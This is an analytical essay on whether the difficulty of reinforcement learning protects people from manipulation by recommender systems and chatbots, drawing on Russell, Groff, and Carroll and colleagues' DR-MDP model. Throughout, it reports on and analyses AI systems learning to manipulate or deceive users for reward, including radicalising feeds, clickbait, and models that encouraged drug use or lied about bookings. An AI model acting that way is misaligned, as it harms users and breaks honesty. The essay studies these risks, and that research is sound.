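# Does the difficulty of reinforcement learning protect people from manipulation by AI?

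## The claim that manipulation is too hard to learn

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it try actions and scoring the results, so that it becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Companies use it for recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees next, and for the language models behind chatbots. In both cases the score often comes from people's clicks, viewing time or thumbs-up ratings. A system can raise such a score by serving people better, but also by changing them so that they click more or approve more easily.

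Influence here means any change in a person's preferences, beliefs or moods that would not have happened had the system done nothing. Much influence is harmless, and some products, such as language tutors, are meant to influence people. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, and that they would not endorse if they understood it. A system rewarded for clicks receives the same reward for a click whether or not it used manipulation to get it.

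Strategies that are rewarded only after many preparatory steps are slow and noisy to learn with reinforcement learning, and training often misses them. Some people find this reassuring because, if manipulating someone takes a long campaign, training might never produce one.

### A feed that earns clicks

Suppose a feed shows a person twenty items every evening and receives one point of reward for each click. The rule it uses to pick the items, usually a neural network, is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, where r₁ is the reward on the first evening, r₂ on the second, and so on. H, the optimization horizon, is the number of steps of future reward used in training to evaluate an action. With H = 1, only that evening's clicks count, and researchers call the system myopic. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*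 (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes RL recommender systems in much these terms, with clicks or other engagement as the reward at each step.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this person clicks on 6 of the 20 items in her feed each evening when it shows her what she already likes. The feed could instead show her strident political posts for thirty evenings. She would click on only 4 items an evening during that campaign, but by the end her interests would have hardened and she would click on 9 an evening afterwards. The campaign loses 60 clicks over the thirty evenings and then gains 3 an evening, so it breaks even on evening 50. It raises her total clicks only if the training horizon is longer than that, so the best policy runs the campaign only then.

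A long horizon makes the campaign worth finding, but training still has to find it, and two problems make that hard. The first is exploration, which means trying varied actions during training. Without it, training never finds a rewarding strategy. If the feed tries the political selection at random on one evening in ten, the chance of thirty such evenings in a row is one in 10³⁰. This figure overstates the difficulty if half a campaign already brings in a few extra clicks, because training can then lengthen the campaign bit by bit. The second problem is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. The first extra clicks arrive after 600 items, in a month when the person may also have followed an election, changed jobs or been ill. Training has to trace those clicks back to the posts of the first week rather than to what the feed showed yesterday.

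### Russell's claim and Groff's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, claimed in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that feeds had already learned to do something like this. Zach Groff quoted the passage and asked what supported it in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as zdgroff (2021).

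Russell argues that algorithms designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item, do so by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than by showing people what they already like to click on. A feed can guess more accurately what a predictable person will click on, which increases clicks and revenue. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this respect, so moving users toward the extremes is profitable. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences. In the longer extract reproduced in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, he also grants that the algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent". So on Russell's view, a fairly simple learner is enough to change people's preferences in this way.

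Even if a policy that changes people would earn more clicks than one that does not, the algorithms in use may not have found it. The invented feed above was built so that such a policy earns more over horizons longer than 50 evenings, but it gives no evidence about whether algorithms in use have found one.

Groff does not doubt that modifying people to make them more predictable "can and must happen in a sufficiently sophisticated system", but he was surprised by the claim that it was already happening. It seemed to him so hard to do that, with the algorithms of the day, any gain would be negligible compared with noise and with the gain from showing people what they are already likely to click on.

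Groff explained the second point when commenters pressed him. He argued that news channels probably change people through prolonged exposure, so a feed would have to recommend many videos to have the same effect (or one video that leads to a lot of watching, which he found unlikely). The clicks on all those videos should then contribute far more to the reward than any later change in the person's behavior. He also distinguished informing people from changing their preferences. A feed might introduce someone to a new channel because people who find that channel go on to click on its later videos, and this need not change what anyone wants. Another participant, Ozzie Gooen, thought the distinction was thin and gave divided opinion on abortion as an example. Under the broad definition of influence above, a change of belief also counts, so the distinction matters less than Groff supposed.

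The effects described in (a) and (b) protect people in different ways. In (a), noise hides a gain that exists. Someone who clicks on 6 items out of 20 on average may click on 4 one evening and 8 the next by chance, so an improvement of half a click is hard to detect. But a platform with millions of users can average away much of the noise if it runs the campaign on enough of them. If, as in (b), showing people their current favorites yields more reward than changing their preferences, over whatever horizon the training uses, then the best policy does not include the campaign and training has missed nothing. That would be good news, but the difficulty of RL would not be the reason for it. Groff's wording could mean either that influence offers no advantage or that it does and the signal gets lost.

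The most damaging reply to Russell in the thread came from a commenter called reallyeli, who argued that people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them, which makes them more radical, and the cycle repeats. Groff said that he also favored this simpler explanation. Reallyeli then imagined a world in which extreme content did not make people's views more predictable, and asked whether training would select a different model. Reallyeli guessed that it would select the same one, since such content gets clicks in the short term anyway. If that is right, Russell's mechanism isn't needed to explain the radicalization, but users are no better off, because they still become more radical.

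In the thread, a commenter named nora disagreed with Groff. As nora put it, Russell's case requires that human preferences be malleable in this way and that recommender algorithms be strong enough to detect the malleability. Nora thought both conditions probably hold.

### Four premises

Groff asked a question about present-day feeds. His doubt can nonetheless serve as the core of a more ambitious argument, which runs as follows:

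1. RL struggles to find long-horizon strategies.
2. Harmful manipulation needs such strategies.
3. The difficulty will last.
4. A protection of this kind is enough to rely on without further checks.

So people need not worry much about manipulation that RL systems learn by themselves.

It would be unfair to attribute this argument to Groff. He asserted something close to premise 1, but only for the algorithms of 2021, and his concession about sufficiently sophisticated systems is hard to reconcile with premise 3. As for premise 4, he looked for checks. He sketched an online experiment in which one group of people would use a recommender system and another would not. Both groups would then enter the same environment, and he would see whether the first had become more predictable. He suspected that the experiment would find no effect, but he advertised for a collaborator anyway. He wrote that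 he would find it "quite scary" if his reasoning about prolonged exposure turned out to be wrong, because people would then be much more vulnerable to current algorithms than he had thought.

The conclusion can be false even if premise 1 is true. Suppose training never finds a campaign longer than a week. A feed can still use a false headline to get a click the same day, so premise 2 is false for that sort of manipulation. If harmful manipulation does always take months, the conclusion depends on premise 3, and a method with better exploration could learn campaigns that long. Premise 4 can be false even if the other three are true of most people most of the time, because an average can hide the few people who are unusually easy to manipulate, and manipulation can become easier to learn without anyone noticing if nobody measures the difficulty.

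The argument needs all four premises, so it is weaker than it seems when each is considered alone. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.8, and treats them as independent, should give all four being true a probability of about 0.41. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, perhaps because people are harder to change than Russell believes. But in that case people would be protected by how hard they are to change, and that protection would hold however good RL became.

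### Lasting, temporary, or beside the point

The safety margin here means the gap between the manipulation that an objective rewards and the manipulation that training finds. With a horizon of 100 evenings, the thirty-evening campaign increases total reward, so it falls inside the margin if training never discovers it. People who agree that there is a margin can still disagree about how long it will last and what it covers.

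Nobody in the exchange over Russell's passage claims that this protection is lasting. The closest is Groff's aside that behavior is malleable "but not that malleable", which concerns the chance that one recommended video leads to a very long spell of watching. Engineers work to fix weak exploration and poor credit assignment, so lasting protection would need to depend on something that better training doesn't change. Groff's aside points to one possibility, a limit on how far people can be influenced at all.

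The view that the margin is temporary has clearer support. Groff's remark about sophisticated systems commits him to it, at least for feeds. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. They expect more powerful optimizers, especially ones with better exploration, to make manipulative behavior more effective, but they did not measure this. Their forecast concerns manipulation that the models had already learned in short conversations, so it suggests that the margin will shrink for long campaigns too, but not when.

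Russell's passage amounts to the view that the difficulty of RL protects people only temporarily, and that for feeds the protection has already ended. He may hold this less firmly than the book suggests, since he co-wrote the paper by Carroll and colleagues, which treats it as an open empirical question whether RL recommenders in current use learn harmful forms of long-term influence.

Another position is that the difficulty of reinforcement learning never protected people from the manipulation that matters. In comments, reallyeli leans toward this view, since content that gets immediate clicks needs no long-term plan. Carroll and colleagues use a model of clickbait to show that influence can be the best policy even at a horizon of one step. In conversations of one or two turns, models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to encourage drug use or to lie about whether a booking had gone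 through, though the users were simulated.

These people say that some harmful manipulation lies outside the margin, but none of them goes quite as far as the position does and says that the rest hardly matters. Carroll and colleagues in fact write that the incentives which come from long horizons "may be most worrying". They and Williams and colleagues give a reason to doubt premise 2 as a general statement, but the margin could still give some protection against long campaigns.

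It also means that the last two positions are compatible. The margin could be temporary for the thirty-evening campaign and absent for tonight's headline, which seems to fit what Williams and colleagues expect better than either position alone. Anyone who holds this combined view has reason to examine what systems already do in a single exchange, as with the headline, and to monitor training methods, because the campaign could become learnable without any change in the reward.

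## When influencing a person is possible, rewarded and learned

According to premise 1, training often misses strategies that would earn a high reward. To test this for manipulation, we need to know which manipulative strategies would earn a high reward. That is hard to work out because the person who supplies the reward changes as they are influenced. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to deal with this problem, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP).

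### A person whose judgments change

The DR-MDP extends the usual mathematical model of RL, the Markov decision process. A Markov decision process has a set S of possible states of the world and a set A of actions the system can take. It also has a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which never changes. A fixed reward function suits chess, where checkmate always wins, but it suits people less well because their preferences can change, and a person may enjoy a video in June that would have disgusted her in January.

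A DR-MDP is written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. The new element, Θ, is the set of cognitive states a person can be in. Each cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world around her. Each θ also has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same video can be worth 5 to her in one cognitive state and −5 in another.

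Somebody then has to decide which of the person's cognitive states to use for scoring outcomes. An RL recommender system trained on clicks uses her current state by default, because each click reflects her state when she makes it. Training maximizes the sum of rewards over the horizon, and each reward comes from R_θ, where θ is her cognitive state at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. The sum gives no special weight to her initial state, so if she would give higher rewards in a different state, moving her there may raise the total.

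To make the notion of influence exact, the model needs a baseline. This is the inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. A person's cognitive state may still drift under this policy, and the probabilities of the paths it could take make up her natural reward evolution. A policy π influences her if it changes those probabilities:

P(θ₁, …, θ_H | π) ≠ P(θ₁, …, θ_H | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy, meaning every policy with the highest expected total, influences the person in this sense. If even one optimal policy leaves her natural evolution unchanged, there is no incentive.

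The definition concerns optimal policies, not trained ones, so someone who knows the model can prove on paper that an influence incentive exists before anyone trains a system. The incentive would exist even if no known training method could find any of those optimal policies.

Carroll and colleagues define "influence incentive" more broadly than the word "incentive" suggests. It need not involve anything like a motive. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible, and the random actions happen to change people. Their definition counts this as an influence incentive, even though the effect on people doesn't change the score. Earlier definitions excluded such side effects on the assumption that they are usually harmless, which Carroll and colleagues doubt.

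The main weakness is the choice of inaction policy. A chatbot can stay silent, but it is unclear what a feed would show if it did nothing. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would serve it by default, and they concede that this is somewhat arbitrary. With a different inaction policy, the same feed could count as influencing people more, less or not at all.

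### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system chooses at every step whether to expose one person, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Exposure puts him in an "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. In his natural state, Bob values exposure at −100 and would want the system never to show him such content, even if he had become a conspiracy theorist. In his influenced state, he values exposure at 100 and would always want it.

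A policy that exposes Bob at every step earns −100 at the first step, when he is still his natural self, and 100 at each step after that. The total over H steps is 100H − 200, which is −100 for one step, 0 for two and 100 for three.

Whether influencing Bob is better than leaving him alone depends on what inaction earns. Carroll and colleagues give a second example, which they describe as mathematically identical to Bob's, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to work out. Leaving her alone earns 10 a step while she is tired. With that value, inaction earns 20 over two steps and influence earns 0, while over three steps inaction earns 30 and influence earns 100. If inaction earned nothing, the two would tie at 0 over two steps, and influence would still earn 100 over three. So the incentive to influence Bob starts at a horizon of three steps on either value,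 which matches the paper's main text. (An appendix table lists his case as one where influence is optimal at every horizon, which cannot be right because influence loses 100 in a single step.) The tie also shows why the definition requires every optimal policy to influence. Over two steps, exposing Bob and leaving him alone would both be optimal, so there would be no influence incentive.

Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would welcome a trainer who got them to exercise. An influence incentive alone therefore doesn't show that the best policy manipulates anyone.

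A critic could object that the example depends on the numbers chosen. If natural Bob hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should object more strongly the longer he would remain one. Suppose he valued the first exposure at −100 times the horizon. Constant exposure would then total −100 at every horizon, and inaction would always score higher. The paper's answer is that influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in return, natural Bob would respond, and the escalation would never end. A simpler reply applies to feeds, where someone appalled by a post can withhold a click, but the feed then loses one point, however much of her future is at stake.

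Influence can be optimal even when the person objects to it in both cognitive states. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in her natural state values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while in her influenced state she values inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction in both states, but two steps of inaction earn 10, while influencing her once and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25. The gain comes entirely from the higher values she gives both actions once she has been influenced. A feed would have the same incentive if it could make someone click more on whatever it shows.

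Changing which version of Bob does the scoring changes when there is an incentive to influence him. If the initial Bob scores every step, converting him is no longer optimal. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, this objective favors keeping him one, even if he later drifts back to his natural state and no longer wants the content. If the final Bob does the scoring, conversion is optimal even at a horizon of one step, because the Bob who would have objected is gone by then. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often permits only inaction.

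### What a long enough horizon guarantees

Theorem 1 in the paper extends the lesson of Bob's case to a class of DR-MDPs under the real-time reward objective. The model must be finite and its transitions deterministic, so that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The person must have exactly two cognitive states, natural and influenced, and start in the natural one. She becomes influenced only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state it can reach, and she can never change back.

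Let r̄ be a policy's average reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. If some policy earns a higher r̄ after the change, by some fixed amount, than the best policy that never changes her, then there is an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

This is because changing her takes a fixed number of steps, to reach the right state and take the influence action, and loses at most a fixed amount of reward. After that, the influencing policy gets more reward per step on average, so over a long enough horizon its accumulated gain exceeds the initial loss. For the invented feed's thirty-evening campaign, any horizon beyond 50 evenings is long enough.

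The theorem gives no figure for "sufficiently long". If the campaign gained a hundredth of a click an evening instead of 3, it would take 6,000 evenings, more than sixteen years, to recover the 60 lost clicks. The incentive would exist in theory but be irrelevant to any system a company would train.

Irreversibility also matters. If the person's interests softened again ten evenings after the campaign ended, the campaign would lose 60 clicks and gain only 30, so no horizon would make it worthwhile. The theorem does not cover Bob either, because he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing. But the system still has an incentive to influence him, since it can keep him in his influenced state by doing what he now rewards. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient for an influence incentive but not necessary. A proof cannot establish how often real feeds and chatbots meet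 these conditions, or come close, because that depends on facts about people.

### How the horizon moves influence in both directions

Carroll and colleagues distinguish three regimes for any given kind of influence and horizon. The system may be unable to bring the influence about, it may be able to but get more reward from another policy, or the influence may be optimal.

They expect many kinds of influence to pass through these regimes in that order as the horizon grows. The invented campaign is impossible with a horizon of less than 30 evenings, possible but not worthwhile from 30 evenings up to the break-even point, and optimal beyond it. Based on this example alone, short horizons would seem safe.

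With clickbait, a longer horizon can remove the influence, because the system then counts the clicks it loses later. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the feed less afterward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that clickbait would earn 8 clicks this evening and honest news would earn 6, but that the disappointed reader would click on only 3 items the next evening, whatever the feed showed. A myopic system shows clickbait, because 8 is more than 6. A system that looks two evenings ahead starts with news, because 6 + 6 = 12 is more than 8 + 3 = 11. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

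The two-evening system could do better still by showing news first and clickbait second, for a total of 6 + 8 = 14. If the interaction ends after two evenings, this is the best policy, because there are no later clicks to lose. If the interaction continues and the system makes a new plan each evening, it keeps putting off the clickbait and never shows it. The paper distinguishes these two meanings of "horizon", the length of the interaction and how far ahead the system plans. The claim that clickbait is optimal only at short horizons is true of planning depth but not of interaction length, because clickbait remains optimal at the last step of an interaction with a known end, however long the interaction lasts.

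The same distinction explains how the definition of influence can use a one-step horizon. If the whole interaction lasted one step, the list θ₁, …, θ_H would contain only the person's initial cognitive state, which no policy could alter. A myopic system has an incentive to influence the person only if the interaction lasts longer than the one step it looks ahead, as it does in any feed that people open every day.

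Some influence is optimal only at intermediate horizons. In setup 8 of their appendix, Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the system makes one choice at the start and must stick to it. Inaction earns a reward of 1 at every step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, by which time the person has changed. It then earns 9 at the third step and 1 less at each step after that, reaching 0 at the twelfth step and then turning negative. The totals are as follows.

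| Horizon in steps | Total from influence | Total from inaction | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | inaction |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | inaction |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | influence |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | inaction |
| 20 | −11 | 20 | inaction |

At a horizon of one step, the influence is impossible. From 2 to 5 steps it is possible but doesn't gain back the reward it gives up, from 6 to 15 it is optimal, and from 16 on its declining returns make it suboptimal again. (A summary table in the appendix lists the rewards after the change as one point lower, which would narrow the range in which influence is strictly better to 7 to 12 steps.) A feed could follow this pattern if it takes a while to get someone hooked, profits for some time and then loses her when she burns out.

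Influence can also switch repeatedly between optimal and suboptimal as the horizon grows. In a deliberately contrived example from the same appendix, influence earns a reward of 1 at every step. The alternative earns ε, a number between 0 and 1, at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence therefore earns more over one step (1 against ε), less over two (2 against 2 + ε) and more again over three (3 against 2 + ε). It is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. Carroll and colleagues don't expect to meet this in practice, but the example rules out any general theorem that influence, once suboptimal, stays that way as the horizon grows.

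A real system can influence people in many ways, and each may start or stop being optimal at a different horizon. A company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may make it optimal for the system to build up an addictive habit in users, which takes longer to produce reward. If the company shortens the horizon again to deal with the habit, the clickbait comes back. No horizon is guaranteed to be free of influence incentives, so a company would have to know how its system could influence its users before it could choose a horizon sensibly.

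### An optimal strategy that training never finds

The discussion so far has been about the best policy, which someone with full knowledge of the model could calculate. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the person's reward functions, and how actions change them, are known. A system in training lacks this information and can learn only from the rewards it receives.

The paper comes closest to discussing learning when it covers influence that is impossible at a given horizon. If a kind of influence takes at least N steps, a system trained with a shorter horizon can't carry it out during training and so can't learn it from the results. A horizon of N steps or more makes the influence possible during training, but doesn't guarantee that the system will learn it.

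An influence incentive is a property of an optimal policy, π*, but a person deals with π̂, the policy that training actually produces. If π* manipulates her and π̂ does not, she is inside the safety margin. If the exposure in Bob's case works by deceiving him, a system with a three-step horizon that ends up doing nothing collects 30 points instead of a possible 100, and it leaves Bob alone because training fell 70 points short. This could easily happen, because trying exposure once loses 100 points and brings no benefit unless the system exposes him again.

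Seeing that the system leaves Bob alone isn't enough to tell what is protecting him. He might be impossible to influence, influencing him might lose the system more reward than it gains, or influence might be optimal but the system hasn't learned it. Only the last case is a safety margin, and it depends on training staying as bad as it is. If influence isn't worthwhile, better training at the same horizon won't lead the system to influence Bob, though a longer horizon might. Groff couldn't have determined from clicks alone whether influence was unprofitable for feeds or merely unlearned. He would also have needed to know how much reward a feed gets from a person it has changed.

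Training can also produce influence that the objective does not favor. In setup 8 with a training horizon of 20 steps, inaction is the better policy by 20 to −11. But if credit assignment is so poor that rewards after the tenth step have no effect on what the system learns, it will behave as if its horizon were 10. Influence is better at that horizon, by 24 to 10, so the system will influence the person although the 20-step horizon gives it no incentive to do so. Poor credit assignment can also prevent influence that the objective favors. If the horizon is 10 but learning reaches only 5 steps, influence is optimal, but over those 5 steps it scores 4 and inaction scores 5, so the system does nothing.

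The difficulty of RL therefore protects people from influence that is rewarded only after a long delay, but it exposes them to influence that raises reward now and lowers it later. A feed trained for the long term will keep showing clickbait if training never links this month's lost readers to last month's headlines. Better credit assignment would help reduce the clickbait, but it would also make the thirty-evening campaign easier to learn.

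## Why long-horizon strategies are hard for training to find

Premise 1, that RL struggles to find long-horizon strategies, is strongest when it rests on four obstacles: exploration, credit assignment, noise in people's behavior, and the slowness and cost of feedback from real people. A system that gets past one obstacle still faces the others. For example, a feed's training process might find a profitable campaign by chance and still credit the wrong posts for it.

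### Trying every step

Suppose a strategy earns reward only if the system takes N particular actions in order. If the system tries each action with probability q during training, independently of the others, it completes the whole strategy with probability q^N. With q = 0.1 and N = 6, that probability is one in a million.

How often a one-in-a-million strategy appears in training depends on how many conversations the developer collects. A laboratory that collects 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the strategy at least once. A platform with ten million users a day, each of whom gives the model one chance to run all six steps, would see it about ten times a day.

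As with the thirty-evening campaign, training is more likely to find the strategy if part of it is rewarded before the whole is complete. If each correct action brought a little extra reward, and one success were enough to learn it, each would take about ten attempts, so the whole strategy would take about sixty instead of a million. A confidence trick is close to the all-or-nothing case, because the victim hands over money only once he fully trusts the trickster. Flattery is further from it, because it can please people from the first sentence.

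Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, worked out how the scarcity of successes affects training. In their simplified model, a task has H steps and the system receives a reward only if it gets all of them right. If q_j is the chance of getting step j right after getting all the earlier ones right, the chance of success is

s_H = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_H

Training samples a batch of B attempts and uses them to estimate the direction in which to adjust the policy. The signal-to-noise ratio of this estimate is proportional to B × s_H, because the information comes from the successes. If every q_j stays below some fixed number less than 1, s_H shrinks exponentially with H, roughly like α^H for some α between 0 and 1. The batch then has to grow like 1/α^H to keep the estimate equally reliable. With α = 0.5, ten extra steps require a batch about 1,000 times larger. Even with a perfect estimate,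 the improvement from one adjustment shrinks like α^(2H), or by a factor of about a million over the same ten steps.

They also tested the idea on a language model with three billion parameters, using chains of school mathematics problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Before training, the model solved 35.06% of chains of two and 3.57% of chains of five. Training only on chains of five raised its score on chains of two to 43.36% but did not improve its score on chains of five, which was 1.49% afterward. When the training chains grew longer in stages, a method called a curriculum, the model solved 9.82% of chains of five.

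This analysis applies to manipulation only where the reward comes all at once at the end. A chatbot that gets a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a long conversation is fairly close to that. A feed gets plenty of signal from clicks every evening, but manipulation is hard for it to learn because the clicks early in a campaign discourage it.

### Bob as a learning problem

Carroll and colleagues used the Bob example to find the best policy. It can also illustrate a misleading reward signal, through a calculation of whether a learner would find that policy. As before, the first exposure earns −100 and each further one earns 100, until the system stops. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that inaction earns 0 and that later rewards count as much as early ones.

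Let p be the chance that the system exposes Bob again once he is in his influenced state. After the first exposure, it makes a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. Over a long horizon, the average number of further exposures in an unbroken run is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p). The first exposure therefore leads to an average total of

−100 + 100 × p/(1 − p)

This total is positive only if p is greater than one half. At p = 0.9 the total is 800, and training makes the first exposure more likely. At p = 0.1 the total is about −89, so training makes the first exposure less likely and moves the system away from the strategy that would earn the most. Over short horizons p has to be higher. With three steps, p + p² must exceed 1, so p must be above about 0.62.

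The system could escape by learning to raise p. With influenced Bob, exposure earns 100 and inaction earns nothing, so every encounter with him raises p. But the system meets influenced Bob only after exposing natural Bob, and training is making that exposure rarer. The outcome depends on the starting probabilities and on how fast training changes each one. If the system starts with a low p and exposes natural Bob only now and then, it will probably settle on leaving him alone, which puts him inside the safety margin.

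A system that can't tell the two Bobs apart can escape more easily. Suppose it exposes Bob with the same probability x at every step. Over many steps, its average reward per step is 100x(2x − 1), which rises with x once x is above one quarter. Training can therefore push this system toward constant exposure from a starting point where it would have pushed the more discerning system toward less exposure.

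The barrier also disappears if some of the people the system trains on are already influenced, perhaps by a friend or an election campaign. For them, exposure earns 100 immediately, so even a myopic system learns to provide it. If the system then treats newly influenced Bob as it treats these people, p is already high when it next tries exposure on natural Bob. A long run of gains follows the loss of 100, so a learner with a long enough horizon will make that first exposure more often.

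*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) describes how researchers in RL and robot control have deliberately used the same principle, building training schedules that restart a system from states close to its goal. A large platform gets something similar without planning it, because its users already include people with every degree of political fervor.

This weakens the protection for feeds but doesn't remove it. Bob needs only one exposure to change, whereas the invented campaign needs thirty evenings, and a feed can learn to serve people with hardened interests without learning how to harden anyone's interests. Learning to serve them may still help it learn to harden interests. Many RL methods estimate how much future reward to expect from a given state. If that estimate is higher for people with hardened interests because they click more, training can credit an evening that moves someone part of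 the way there, without waiting for the extra clicks.

### Crediting the right action

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method for language models, samples several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. It gives every action in an attempt the same credit, which is positive if the attempt scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. A good opening move therefore gets negative credit whenever the attempt ends up scoring below average.

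*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a small language model trained with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that need at most four steps, but on only 53.5% of those that need more than seven. Between 39% and 47% of attempts during training completed part of the task and got no reward for it. At the worst point in training, when different attempts took the same action in the same situation, over 40% of these actions received positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another.

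They add that over 73% of attempts gave no learning signal because they failed, but this overstates the problem. Under GRPO, a failed attempt gives no signal only when every attempt in its group fails. If another attempt at the same task succeeds, the failed one counts against the actions it took, which is how the contradictory credit arises.

Their remedy is to give partial reward at milestones, such as picking up the right object, and to compare attempts separately for each stretch between milestones. This raised success on the long tasks to 92.9%, close to the 96.8% it achieved on short ones. So for tasks of this length, the difficulty came largely from how GRPO assigns credit. The remedy needs an environment that shows when the system has reached a milestone. A feed has no direct signal that someone's interests have hardened by a third, though a steady rise in her clicks on political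 posts might serve as one.

An experiment with web agents, which are language models that operate a browser, shows how poor credit assignment affects behavior. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps per task. They kept only the successful attempts and trained the model to imitate them, which reinforces every action in those attempts, whether it helped or not.

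The agent with a limit of 5 steps learned quickly, but got worse with further training and often stopped too early. The agent with a limit of 20 steps learned much more slowly. At first it associated going back and clicking random links with success, because these actions had appeared in attempts that happened to succeed, and it needed several rounds of training to recover. In a larger experiment on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, the untrained model succeeded on 55.8% of tasks. Training with a limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1%, and training with a limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2%.

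These results are weaker evidence about strategies that need 20 or 30 steps than they appear to be. Most tasks on WebArena, the benchmark behind the comparison of 5, 10 and 20 steps, take about 6 steps, so the higher limits mainly allowed aimless steps. Agents with longer limits did better on the harder sites, where they had to explore. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Training with a fixed limit of 50 steps helped on a benchmark of complicated tasks across several apps but became unstable on another benchmark. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns against any general formula here, because the noise in training also depends on how the actions relate to one another and on which attempts the system makes.

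The superstitious clicking complicates the idea that the difficulty of reinforcement learning protects people from manipulation. A feed algorithm that credits everything it showed in a high-reward month may learn to influence people in ways that don't increase its reward, just as the agent learned to click random links.

Much recent research tries to replace a single reward at the end of a task with signals for individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) found this pattern across 1,547 papers on long tasks, though one person sorted the papers, largely by automatic rules. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that training could use about 0.2% of attempts on average when only final outcomes were rewarded, compared with about 95% under the paper's own method.

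*Self-Credit* (2026) may matter more for manipulation because its method doesn't need milestones from the environment. As the model works, it writes summaries that cite the turns it identifies as critical. Training compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts, then gives those turns extra weight. This method beat the strongest earlier ones on search and research tasks. It isn't specific to search, so a chatbot could in principle use it to identify the remark that persuaded a person. It might pick the wrong remark, though, because a person's reasons are harder to check than a search result.

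### How many people it takes to see a small effect

A standard rule of thumb shows how much noise matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16σ²/δ²

people. Here σ² is the variance of whatever is being measured, and δ is the difference between the group averages. For an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, this gives 16/0.0001 = 160,000 people per group. If people's clicks vary with a standard deviation of 2 an evening, that effect is one fiftieth of a click.

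A laboratory couldn't recruit 320,000 people for such a study. With a more realistic 200 per group, it could reliably detect only effects above about 0.28 standard deviations. For a platform with 100 million users, 320,000 people are about 0.3% of users, and a routine software test could include them. Noise therefore hides weak influence from outside researchers much better than from the company's own training, so independent studies could miss what the platforms learn to do.

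Some effects are too small for even a large platform to detect, because halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. An effect of 0.001 standard deviations would take 16 million people per group.

The rule applies to a single planned comparison between two policies. Training is harder in that it involves a search over a vast number of policies. But an update doesn't require a statistically significant result. Training can consist of many small updates based on weak evidence, and many of the chance errors cancel out.

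Noise gives little protection against strong influence. Over 100 evenings, the invented thirty-evening campaign brings a net gain of 150 clicks per person. Suppose people's totals over that period vary with a standard deviation of 200 clicks. The effect is then 0.75 standard deviations, and under the rule, detecting it takes only about 28 people per group. If the feed ever ran the full campaign on a few dozen people, noise would not hide the result. People are protected from this campaign because the feed is so unlikely to try it. Groff's worry that noise would swamp the gain applies more to influence that changes each person very little.

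### Feedback from real people

A chess program can play millions of games in a short time, but more computing power can't speed up a campaign that takes a person 100 evenings. A platform can run the campaign on a million people at once, but it still has to wait 100 evenings for the full results, which training can then use to revise the policy for the next round.

Shen and colleagues ran ten rounds of training in some of their web experiments. If each round lasted 100 evenings, ten rounds would take nearly three years, and by then the users, posts and politics would have changed. A platform can save time by learning from records of past behavior or by acting on early signs of change, such as clicks in the first week. But records help only if they contain something like the campaign, and early signs can be misleading because, as in the invented example, clicks may fall before they rise.

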